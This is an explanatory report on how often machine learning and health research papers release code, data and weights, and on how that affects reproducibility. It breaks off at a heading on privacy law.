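# Code and data sharing in computer science and academic health research, and what corporate AI labs withhold

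## What has to be released before others can check a machine learning result?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. For most results, a team builds a model, runs it on some data and publishes the score. To check that score, a reader needs the paper and its artifacts, which are anything the researchers release besides the text, such as the program, the data, the finished model or the logs. Computer scientists have come to expect at least some artifacts with a paper. Academic health researchers release fewer of them. Companies now produce many of the most important results in artificial intelligence (AI), but they often publish without the detail others would need to repeat the work.

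### How researchers train and test a model

Suppose a team wants a model that takes a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and outputs the probability that it shows cancer. (The example has a real counterpart: a Google mammography model became the subject of a public dispute over missing code in 2020.) The team starts with data: images $x_i$ from a hospital, each with a label $y_i$ that is 1 if a biopsy found cancer and 0 if not. The model is a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, often many millions of numbers, which are random at the start. The training code runs the function on a batch of images, computes the average error $L(\theta)$ against the labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

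$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. It is one of the hyperparameters, the settings the team chooses before training, which also include the batch size and the number of passes through the data. After many thousands of steps, the team stops training and saves the weights $\theta$. Using the model then requires only those weights and the inference code, which loads them, crops and rescales a new image the way the training code did, and outputs $f_\theta(x)$.

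To test the model, the team holds back some images from the start and measures how well the finished model does on them. How the team divided the images is part of the experiment. If pictures of the same woman are in both the training and test images, the score will probably be too high, and nobody can tell that from the score alone.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A paper might report that its model catches 90% of cancers. In *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish three conditions that such a result has to meet.

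- Technical reproducibility: the same code on the same images gives the same 90%.
- Statistical reproducibility: the claim holds up when chance falls differently. Somebody retrains the model from other random starting weights, or divides the same hospital's patients differently, and gets 89% or 91%. If the authors claimed to beat an older model, the new one should still win.
- Conceptual reproducibility, or replicability: the finding holds under conditions that match only its general description, for instance at another hospital, with another make of scanner. How hard this is depends on the claim. "Finds cancer in mammograms" promises a lot more than "finds cancer in mammograms from this clinic".

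A result can pass the technical and statistical tests and still be worthless. If the hospital sent most suspected cancers to one scanner, the model may detect traces of that scanner instead of signs of a tumour. Others could then reproduce the 90% exactly, and it would hold up however they reshuffled the patients, but it would fall sharply at another hospital.

Researchers don't use terms like "replicability" consistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), for instance, defines replicability as a different team writing its own code and getting qualitatively similar results, possibly on different data.

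### From text alone to a full release

An outsider who has only the paper's text can judge whether the method makes sense and can try to rebuild it. But if a rebuilt mammogram model catches 80% of cancers instead of the reported 90%, it is hard to tell whether the original result was wrong, the outsider misread a step, or the paper left out a hyperparameter.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he allowed some difference in the numbers (a claimed 700-fold speed-up passed if he measured 300-fold). He was the only implementer and picked papers that interested him, many of them describing well-known methods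 that he wanted for his own software library. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off. He also wrote to authors about 50 of the papers, and succeeded with 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. The 63.5% is therefore the success rate of a skilled and persistent person using the text and some correspondence, and most readers would do worse.

Pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in program-like steps, helps less than one would expect. Raff had more success reproducing papers with no pseudocode, or with pseudocode that was nearly real code, than papers with terse lists of steps that refer to other parts of the text. Of 57 papers with such lists, he had to read 29 six or more times.

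A web server or paid interface lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs while the company keeps the model on its own machines. If privacy rules let it upload the images, a second hospital could run the mammogram model on its own patients and test whether the finding holds for them. But the hospital could not tell whether the interface runs the model described in the paper, or be sure that the model will still be available next year. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examines software engineering studies that relied on commercial language models. Only five were fit for a reproduction attempt, and none of the five reproduced fully, with up to 30 repetitions each.

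An open-weight release consists of the weights and the inference code. It gives outsiders a fixed copy of the model that nobody can alter or withdraw. They can rerun the original test if the test images are public, and try the model on any other data. This may be the most valuable level of release for a hospital deciding whether to use the model. But it does not show how the weights were produced. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, point out that one can hardly tell from the parameters alone what data and training scheme were used. If test images had slipped into the training data, the score would be meaningless even though it reproduced perfectly. Outsiders also cannot check the statistical reproducibility of the training, because the weights come from a single run that they have no way to repeat.

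With the training code, outsiders can see how a model was trained, check the code for mistakes, compare it with the paper, and train the same kind of model on their own images. But if the original images stay private, they can't reproduce the reported score, and if their own score is lower, they can't tell whether the method or the data is the cause.

A fully open release adds the data, so an outsider can retrain from scratch, change the random start, redo the split and search the images for duplicates. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* that if the original splits are missing, an independent team has to spend time and computing power looking for ones that give comparable results. They also note that a different hardware or software setup can shift scores enough to change the conclusion where the margin is small. Even with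 a fully open release, testing replicability requires data from another source.

### How much difference code and data make

The usual evidence that sharing code matters comes from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). They set out to reproduce the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, but dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the authors. They reproduced 5 of the 15 papers that shared only data (one fully, four partly) and 6 of the 7 that shared both code and data (five fully, one partly).

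"Fully" is a generous word here. It means that every experiment the team managed to finish agreed with the paper, and the team did not finish all the experiments for any of those five. In one case it finished one out of ten. (The study's paper-by-paper listing also labels some of these cases differently from its summary. The summary counts are the ones that follow from the stated rule.)

Seven and fifteen are small numbers. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed share $\hat p$ out of $n$ attempts:

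$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. (The simpler textbook formula would run past 100% for 6 out of 7.) Coakley and colleagues apply it to these same counts. It gives about 15 to 58% for data alone and about 49 to 97% for code and data. The ranges overlap slightly, and Fisher's exact test, which is made for small counts like these, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. So the sample supports the view that code helps, but hardly says how much, and "86%" should not travel as if it were a property of open papers in general.

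Sharing code probably helps because people run it, and not just because careful authors both share code and write papers that are easier to reproduce. Raff tried to reproduce papers without looking at the authors' code, and whether they had released any made no significant difference to his success. If sharing were mainly a sign of careful work, he should have succeeded more often with the papers whose code was released.

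Newer work with AI agents, programs that carry out long software tasks by themselves, supports the same conclusion. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent tested reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights. It reproduced 27% of those without weights, where it had to train the model first, and 12% of those without code. These percentages will soon be out of date as agents improve, but their order probably won't change.

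Gundersen and colleagues also conclude, on what seems to be weaker evidence, that the quality of the documentation matters for data but not for code. The data problems look serious. All five papers whose named dataset differed from the version online failed, and so did all four that did not describe how the data had been split. But the study could only find untidy code in the seven papers whose authors shared code, and six of those succeeded. With only one failure, it had almost no chance of detecting harm from bad code documentation.

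### Why released code is not enough

In 2012 Christian Collberg and a colleague at the University of Arizona wanted to test the claims of a computer security paper and asked its authors for the system. They received no code, and when they made a request under public records law, the authors' university asked for $2,263.66 to search for and produce the relevant emails. *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016), which grew out of this experience, covers systems research such as databases, compilers and security, not machine learning. It tests only whether the source code can be obtained and whether it builds, meaning that it compiles into a program that can start. This is a very low standard, since it doesn't involve checking the results.

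Collberg and Proebsting began with 601 papers and excluded some, such as those whose results did not rest on code or needed special hardware. For 32.3% of the rest, their assistants obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes. The figure rose to 48.3% with unlimited time, and to 54.0% when they included systems whose authors said they would build with reasonable effort. Later papers often misreport these numbers. For instance, Coakley and colleagues present the 48.3% as a share of 601 papers that had shared code, but 601 was the starting total and many of those papers came with no code.

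Whether code builds also depends on who tries to build it. Brown University's public recheck, *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, lists 34 systems that Collberg's group had reported as not building but other people found to build. It lists no systems that the group had reported as building but others found not to build.

Released code may run and still not be the code that produced the published result. When Collberg and Proebsting asked authors whether their published version was the one behind the paper, 83.1% of 177 said yes, 12.4% said no but could supply the right version, and 4.5% said the right version was no longer available. The code may also implement a different method from the one the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (2026), which studies such discrepancies, counts mismatches in formulas, algorithms or logic but excludes differing hyperparameters, since users can usually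 reset those. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who average the outputs of several models to raise a benchmark score, barely mention this in the paper, and release code without that step. If a mammogram team reported the result of averaging ten models but released only one, others would fall a little short of 90% and not know why.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how often machine learning results can be reproduced from what is released. It covers 36 papers with code from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Five people separately tried to reproduce each of 1,463 reported results. A result counted as a match if the published score lay within about three standard deviations or 1% of the five people's average, whichever was wider. Of the results, 70.3% matched, 12.5% ran but gave different numbers, 12.7% stopped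 at missing files, software conflicts or defects in the code, and 4.4% needed more computing power or access than the team had. The match rate overstates reproducibility in the field, because 14 of the 50 papers first drawn had already been excluded for missing code or artifacts, computing needs or closed models.

Know-how was much of what was missing from the released code. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent repair each codebase and add a working software environment, scripts to launch each experiment and a guide to the choices the agent had made. The average success rate of four AI models on results that people had already reproduced rose from 76.4% with the raw code to 92.6% with the repaired package.

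A guide cannot make up for missing hardware. Even with access to a computing cluster, Raff never reproduced a paper that needed one. He suspected immature software or undocumented details of how the original cluster worked, but could not tell which. When training a model takes more machines than a university can afford, outsiders can read the training code but not run it, so they can test only the finished weights.

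## Why did machine learning researchers come to expect released code, and how many release it?

In 2014 about one in eight experimental papers at the leading AI conferences linked to their authors' code, and by 2024 more than two in three did. This change came about in several steps rather than through a single rule. Researchers first got used to sharing test data, then made their papers free to read, and later found that others use and cite a method more readily when it comes with a working program. The largest conferences only began to ask for code explicitly in 2019, when many authors were already supplying it.

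### Shared test data and free papers

Machine learning researchers can rarely predict from theory which of two learning algorithms will do better on real data, so they compare them by experiment, using the same data for both. In the 2000s they could download datasets from a repository at the University of California, Irvine, and from an archive in Toronto called Delve. Delve never caught on, presumably because its datasets were too small to show convincingly that one method beat another. MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (tiny photographs) and ImageNet (over a million labelled photographs) became widely used. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) report in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* that more than 30,000 research works cite them.

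Researchers who test their methods on the same data also want each other's code. When a team tests a new method on a shared dataset such as ImageNet, reviewers will want it compared with the best earlier methods, or baselines. The team can copy the published scores, but if it changes anything, such as the image size or the amount of training, it has to run the baselines itself. Rebuilding a baseline from its paper can take weeks, and doing it badly will make the team's own method look better by comparison. Contests also encourage code sharing, since everybody works on the same task and some organisers provide a complete starting codebase. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had a competition track since 2017 and held 23 contests in 2021.

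Neighbouring fields share much less. Zhou and colleagues found code with about 5% of recent papers at the main robotics conference and 2.6% at the main conference on control theory, against roughly 60% at NeurIPS. Robotics code often works only with one laboratory's machines, and control theorists rely more on proofs. Neither conference asked for code in its call for papers. (The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because for NeurIPS the team also looked papers up on a website that collects code links.)

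The papers themselves became free around the turn of the century. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) in 2000, and it was free to read online from the start. In 2001, most of the editorial board of the field's established journal, *Machine Learning*, left for JMLR. Forty members signed the letter that Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They objected that a university paid $1,050 a year for full access and an individual $120, while authors received none of the money. The publisher, Kluwer, had also barred authors from posting their articles on their own web pages, a rule it changed after the resignations. By JMLR's own account, it already ranked first of 74 AI journals in the 2002 citation listings.

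The letter's main argument was that researchers earn nothing from sales and gain from having readers, so any barrier between author and reader hurts the author. That argument applies equally to code, although the letter did not include a request to release it.

### The 2007 appeal for open software

*The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) called on machine learning researchers to release their software as open source. Few published their programs at the time. An earlier informal survey had asked authors in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* whether others could have the systems they described, and about a third said the systems were unavailable. The paper also describes a dispute in the journal in which one team could not reproduce another's results and the original team blamed differences between operating systems.

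Sonnenburg and colleagues list six obstacles to releasing code. Many researchers did not count software as science, or believed that opening the source ruled out commercial use. Some were embarrassed by their programming. Vagueness could help a paper through review, because reviewers cannot find flaws in steps that are left out. Reviewers accepted papers without code because they had always done so. Finally, releasing software did little for a researcher's career. One well-known method had 766 citations, while its freely available software, which had no peer-reviewed paper of its own, had 78. In bioinformatics, researchers cite the published description of a program every time they use it, and the description of one version of the BLAST search tool had 20,540 citations.

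Their remedy was to make software citable. JMLR opened a section for open-source software, where authors submit the source code with a description of up to four pages, and reviewers judge the design and documentation as well as the novelty. A participant in the workshop behind the idea argued in a blog post, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), that resources follow recognition and citation, so software needs peer review and citations to attract them. The new section rewarded people who built general tools, but it did not require researchers to release the code behind the experiments in ordinary papers.

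### Faster publication and easier sharing

Over the next decade researchers moved away from journals, instead posting papers on arXiv, a free server for work that has not yet been peer reviewed, and submitting them to annual conferences, which decide within months. Submissions to one conference, NeurIPS, rose from 1,219 in 2010 to 6,743 in 2019. Conference papers have page limits, and as methods grew more complicated, some details appeared only in the code, so readers needed it to build on recent results.

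Sharing code also became much easier. In 2007 the field had many separate toolboxes that did not work well together. By the late 2010s most researchers wrote in Python, using common frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which supply the standard parts of a neural network and run them on graphics processors. They put their code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 36,679 papers from ten conferences. Of the GitHub repositories (project folders) for these papers, 67% were mainly in Python and another 8% in Jupyter notebooks, which usually contain Python. A researcher who downloaded someone else's code in 2019 could probably read it, and often already had the framework installed.

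The share of papers with code rose from about 5% in 2010 to about 35% in 2019. The increase began well before any large machine learning conference had a checklist. By the time Lin and colleagues tested the links, 8.1% no longer led to any code.

Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with their repositories, made released code easier to find, though it listed only about half of the papers for which Lin and colleagues found code. When the site closed in 2025, researchers lost an index and a source of data that both Lin's team and Zhou's had relied on to study code release.

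### What authors gain from releasing code

A method with working code makes a convenient baseline because the next team can run it in an afternoon. That team will then cite the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues say they know researchers who refuse to compare their work with any paper that has no code.

Citation counts fit this account. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without, in a study of five conferences between 2021 and 2025. A few very highly cited papers can skew an average, but Zhou and colleagues compared medians for NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021, and the median for papers with code was never lower than for papers without. The most-cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code.

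None of this shows that releasing code doubles a paper's citations. Authors may be more willing to clean up and publish the code for their best work. Theoretical papers often have no code to release and may also have a smaller audience. A famous laboratory might attract citations with or without a repository. It would help to check whether citations sped up when authors added code a year or two after publication, but neither study does this. Reuse is also very uneven. When repositories acknowledge the code they build on, 81.5% of the acknowledgements go to the most popular fifth of acknowledged repositories. So even if code brings citations, the typical author probably gains much less than the average suggests.

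Peer review offers a weaker incentive to release code. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Reviewers scored papers with a code link 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but the conferences accepted them at nearly the same rate as papers without one. At NeurIPS in 2019, however, submissions with code got higher overall scores.

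### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

That year NeurIPS introduced a policy on code, a reproducibility checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University who also worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, led the work. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe the program in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*.

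The policy was mild. It applied only to papers that present a new algorithm and test it experimentally, and even for those, code was "expected but not enforced". Authors could wait until the deadline for final versions, months after submission, so reviewers could not count on seeing the code. Authors could also release a new implementation instead of the program they had run, and could leave out private data, special hardware and commercial libraries if they explained what was missing and why. A paper could therefore comply fully even if outsiders had no way to reproduce its results.

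Authors had to fill in the checklist, answering yes, no or not applicable to items such as links to the code and data, the range of hyperparameters they tried, the number of runs, error bars and the computing hardware. They were free to answer no. Pineau and colleagues modelled the form largely on *Nature*'s checklist for life sciences papers. Health researchers had far more experience with such forms, and a register of them now lists over 400.

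One objection researchers raised to the code policy was that people who rerun the authors' code will also rerun its mistakes, whereas someone who rewrites the program from the paper might discover them. Pineau and colleagues grant that independent rewriting is valuable, but reply that checking a result is much easier with the original code. Reviewers seem to have agreed, since in 3,881 cases a reviewer who had no code wished for it. When authors provided code, reviewers looked at it in 2,255 of 5,298 cases and found it useful in 1,315.

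Fewer than half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2018 had code, and 74.4% did in 2019. The 2019 figure varies with the counting method. Zhou and colleagues found code for just over 60% of that year's papers by searching the text for GitHub links and then checking Papers with Code. Lin and colleagues counted only links in the text to the authors' own code and found a little over 40%. Counts based on authors' own statements tend to be too high. About 40% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019 claimed to include code, and reviewers confirmed it for 71.5% of those.

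### How many papers link to code now

Coakley and colleagues published the largest count in June 2026. It covers all 56,800 main-conference papers from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three big machine learning conferences, and at AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly. Since nobody could read that many papers, they had a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, do it. For each paper it had to say whether the work was experimental (52,328 papers were), and whether the text documented each of seven things:

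- open code
- open datasets
- how the authors split the data
- pseudocode
- hardware
- software versions
- the experimental setup, including hyperparameters

The model also had to quote the passage that supported each answer. The team developed the model's instructions on 400 papers that people had already labelled, then labelled another 160 randomly chosen papers by hand to test it. For code, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was above 90%.

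Among experimental papers, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share that used open data rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Full documentation remained rare in 2024, when 43% of the papers covered at least five of the seven items but only 1.7% covered all of them.

These figures overstate how much researchers share because the definitions are loose. A paper counts as having "open code" if it mentions a link. The model could not follow links, so an empty repository counts as much as a complete one. A paper counts as having "open data" if it uses a well-known public dataset such as ImageNet, even if the team shared no data of its own, so the 91% mostly reflects the use of common benchmarks. Researchers who collect new data share it less often. Of the NLP submissions with new data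 in Magnusson and colleagues' study, about 29% offered no download.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate how many papers an independent team could reproduce. They take the success rates from the small replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone, and weight them by how common each kind of paper is. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had open data only:

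$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64$$

The result equals the share of papers with both only by coincidence. The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Nobody reran any of these papers. The calculation uses fixed success rates, so the estimate necessarily rises when more papers link to code, and the rise isn't separate evidence that the research became more reliable.

The 2024 estimate would be about 35% using the low ends of the 95% confidence intervals for these rates, and about 78% using the high ends. It also assumes that rates measured on papers from 2012 to 2016 hold for every conference and year since. The estimate would drop to 54% if whole papers with code had the same match rate as individual results in ReproBridge, about 70%.

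Coakley and colleagues say that the estimate excludes the 9% of papers with private data, since no success rate exists for them. But these papers remain in the total, so the formula in effect counts every one as a failure. Leaving them out raises the estimate to 70% for 2024 and to 42% for 2014, when 32% of papers used private data. Reproducibility would still have improved, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.3.

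### Did checklists cause the rise?

Zhou and colleagues found a 20.6% increase in papers with code between 2018 and 2019, the largest in their data, and describe the NeurIPS programme as a core reason code sharing has been high since. Pineau and colleagues were more careful and wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme affected the quality of papers.

Coakley and colleagues tested the idea by fitting one straight line to the yearly percentages before each conference introduced its checklist and another to those after. If checklists help, the second line should be steeper. For open code, the slopes in percentage points per year were:

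| Conference | Checklist introduced | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.47 | 4.42 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 4.92 | 0.00 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.67 | 1.42 |

Only IJCAI sped up, and only slightly. Across all seven items and five conferences, 15 of the 35 slopes became steeper. If checklists made no difference and each slope were equally likely to go up or down, 15 or more would go up with probability

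$$\sum_{k=15}^{35} \binom{35}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{35} \approx 0.84$$

so the result gives no sign that checklists helped.

This test would miss some real effects, though. Suppose the share of papers with code had been 40, 45 and 50% in the three years before a checklist, and 65, 70 and 75% in the three years after. The checklist would have immediately added ten points, but both lines would rise by five points a year. The 2019 jump at NeurIPS may have been like this. The lines after the change also cover few years. ICML's covers only two, and a line fits any two points perfectly. Growth also has to slow as a share approaches 100%, with or without a checklist. And many authors submit to several of these conferences, so a habit they pick up at one will spread to the others and make the effect of a checklist harder to isolate.

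Hardware reporting grew faster at all five conferences after the change, and at NeurIPS its growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. At NeurIPS, which has had its checklist longest, growth sped up for five of the seven items, but not for open code or open data. This makes sense because an author can add a sentence about hardware in a minute, while preparing code for release takes days and may need an employer's permission.

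The NLP checklist shows a similar pattern. Magnusson and colleagues compared its answers with a hand check of 50 earlier papers, and authors appeared to report eight of ten items more often once the checklist existed. But the share of submissions claiming a code link was 46% and did not rise over 2020 and 2021. Some authors also seem to have ticked boxes without thinking. Papers with more "yes" answers generally had a better chance of acceptance, but those with "yes" to everything did worse than that trend predicts.

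Checklists probably got authors to write down more details, but they can't be the main cause of the long rise in code release, which started before them and continued at much the same pace. NeurIPS's request for code may well have caused a one-time increase. Its effect is hard to separate from the checklist's because both were introduced in the same year, but ICML also asked for code in 2019, without a checklist, and 67% of its final papers included it.

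### Has code release started to fall?

In September 2026 Hicsonmez and colleagues reported that code release fell markedly in 2025 at all five conferences they studied: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They covered about 55,000 papers from 2021 to 2025. Their test was stricter than looking for a link. A program extracted the web addresses from each paper, a small language model picked the one most likely to hold the authors' code, and the program tried to download the repository. The model then checked the files for training code, test code (inference code and evaluation scripts) and weights.

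Their counts, divided by the number of accepted papers, give these percentages of papers with training or test code:

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 44.1 |
| ICCV (every two years) | 42.1 | – | 47.9 | – | 41.0 |
| ICLR | 47.7 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| ICML | 31.3 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 44.5 |
| NeurIPS | 38.4 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

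The code-sharing rate fell by seven points at ICCV and by one or two at CVPR, NeurIPS and ICLR, and it rose at ICML. The small drop at ICLR disappears if one divides by only the papers that Hicsonmez and colleagues managed to download. They call the overall change a "marked decline", which is too strong for these numbers. Elsewhere in the same paper they write of stagnation, which describes the table better.

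The share of papers releasing training code fell at every conference between the last two editions, from 43 to 39% at CVPR, 46 to 35% at ICCV, 49 to 45% at ICLR, 40 to 39% at ICML and 47 to 36% at NeurIPS. More papers now release only what others need to run or test a model, and their number at NeurIPS rose from 153 to 681 in a year. Even fewer papers release weights, between 16 and 26% in 2025.

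Part of the drop may be temporary. Hicsonmez and colleagues gathered their citation data in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, researchers with NeurIPS 2025 papers had had only weeks since the conference to finish theirs. Many repositories say "code coming soon", and some are later completed. The NeurIPS figures for 2025 also look odd. The language model picked out a supposed code link in 96% of the papers, up from 86% a year earlier, and 41% of these links failed to open, up from 25%. It may have picked the wrong link more often, perhaps because NeurIPS papers now include the checklist, which contains its own links. Repeating the count in a year or two would show how much of the decline is real.

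The two large studies also seem to disagree about 2024, with 69% of papers in one and about half in the other. Most of the gap comes from what they count. At ICLR 2024, Hicsonmez and colleagues found a likely code link in 85% of accepted papers, a repository that opened for 64%, and training or test code for 52%. Coakley and colleagues counted mentions of a link, so their figure should be higher. They also left out theoretical papers, which raises the percentage by a few points.

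The two studies show similar trends where they cover the same conferences and years. Coakley and colleagues find no growth at ICLR from 2022 to 2024, and the table shows 52% in all three years. At ICML, both studies find growth of one or two points between 2023 and 2024. At NeurIPS, one study finds that the share of papers with code links has risen by about five points a year since 2019, and the other finds that the share with working repositories rose by about four points a year between 2021 and 2024. The studies can't be compared for 2025, because the count by Coakley and colleagues ends in 2024. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a reader who wants to run the code. They show that slightly fewer than half of recent papers at these conferences lead to a repository with usable contents.

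## Why does academic health research share less data and code?

Well below 1% of medical research papers share code, compared with nearly half of papers at the big machine learning conferences, and only about 2% of medical papers come with data that readers can download. Patient privacy, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. It does prevent some data from being shared, but medical researchers who don't work with patients rarely share their data either, and statistical code seldom reveals anything about patients. Sharing also depends on who gets credit for a dataset, what journals require, and whether anyone asks for the code.

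### How much health researchers share

Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, combined 105 earlier studies that had looked for shared data or code in a total of 2.1 million medical articles. They separated declared sharing, where a paper says its data are public, from actual sharing, where somebody checked and could get them. For articles published between 2016 and 2021 they estimated (with 95% confidence intervals):

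| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 8% (5 to 11%) | 2% (1 to 3%) |
| Public code | 0.3% (0 to 1%) | 0.1% (0 to 0.3%) |

The estimates for declared sharing (8%) and actual sharing (2%) rest on different sets of articles, so the gap between them does not mean that three out of four authors broke a promise. Data also counted as actually shared only if they were available immediately. For research on covid-19, the estimate for actual sharing (11%) was higher than the one for declared sharing (9%), which would make little sense if both described the same articles. Only eight of the 105 studies had a low risk of bias on all four of the team's criteria.

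Still, the estimates are probably roughly right. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020, in which 9% promised to make all their data public and 3% did so. Code sharing may be a little more common than Hamilton's team estimated, as 1.4% of two million open-access medical articles published up to March 2024 declared that they shared code.

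Between 2014 and 2020, the share of articles whose authors declared their data public rose from about 4% to 9%, but actual data sharing showed no clear rise. Declared and actual code sharing both stayed flat.

Researchers who released their data were about 42 times as likely as others to release their code (interval 12 to 146). It seems a small group shares whatever it can and most researchers share nothing.

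Many authors offer their data "on request" instead. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested this offer in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, using articles that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of the articles, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. When the team wrote to them, 1,538 never replied, 132 replied but did not supply the data, and 122 (6.8%) sent them. According to The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022), the reasons authors gave for not sharing included having no consent or ethics approval to share, having left the project or institution, and having misplaced the data.

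This test may be a little harsh, because the request came as an invitation to take part in a study of data sharing, which a busy researcher might ignore more readily than a colleague's scientific question. Of the authors who replied, nearly half sent their data. But other attempts have not gone much better. Across twelve studies that Hamilton and colleagues reviewed, between 0 and 37% of requests for data succeeded. Hamilton and colleagues did better with their own requests, getting what they needed from 20 of 44 teams whose datasets were not fully public. But those teams study data sharing and so had an interest in openness, and their data described articles, not patients.

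### Health papers at machine learning conferences

Most medical papers report conventional statistics, so comparing medical papers in general with machine learning papers confuses differences in subject with differences in method. McDermott and colleagues made a fairer comparison by reading 511 papers presented at machine learning conferences from 2017 to 2019, some on health and some on other subjects, and recording how each handled code, data and uncertainty.

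| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| released code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| used a public dataset | 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| tested on several datasets | 23% | 80% | 58% |
| reported the variance of results | 44% | 21% | 32% |

(An early version of the study, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), gave 13% for code and 51% for public data in health, from a smaller sample.)

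The health papers came out of the same conference culture as the others but had code about half as often. That gap is much smaller than the one between machine learning and medicine as a whole. The samples and definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but researchers' discipline seems to matter more than whether their data come from patients.

The figures on multiple datasets matter most for replicability, because researchers can only test it with data from more than one source. Few datasets cover several hospitals, and McDermott and colleagues note that researchers make limited use of those that do.

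Health papers reported variance, the spread of scores over repeated runs, more often than general machine learning papers, which reported it 37% of the time. This may be because health datasets tend to be small, so a single split of the patients can easily give a score that is high by chance, or because researchers trained in medical statistics are used to reporting a margin of error.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) extended the evidence to 2024 in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*. They gathered 528 papers from three conferences on AI for health and 2,082 papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. They used a program to search each paper's main text for the names of four code-hosting services, such as GitHub, and of well-known public datasets. Code sharing rose at the conferences, though at least 58% of recent papers at one of the three still shared no code. In the PubMed papers,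 code sharing hardly changed and stayed below 20%. About 60 to 70% of the conference papers mentioned a public dataset, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers.

A paper may mention GitHub only to credit someone else's tool. When Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand, the program and the human readers each counted seven papers with code, but they agreed on only five. The totals matched because the errors cancelled out. For public data, the program found 10 papers where the readers found 15, so the 25% figure for PubMed is probably too low. The PubMed search covered open-access papers that mention both AI and healthcare, so some may not have trained a model. It excluded papers whose index entries contained words like "review" or "education".

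The paper's headline figure is that 74% of AI-for-health papers use private data or share no code. This is slightly too low by the paper's own counts. It should be at least 76%, because another of the paper's figures indicates that only about 24% of papers share code.

Conference papers and PubMed papers on the same subject differ a lot in how often they share code. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to conferences that require code. Conference authors are also more likely to be computer scientists, who may share code out of habit, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

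### Privacy law and patients' consent

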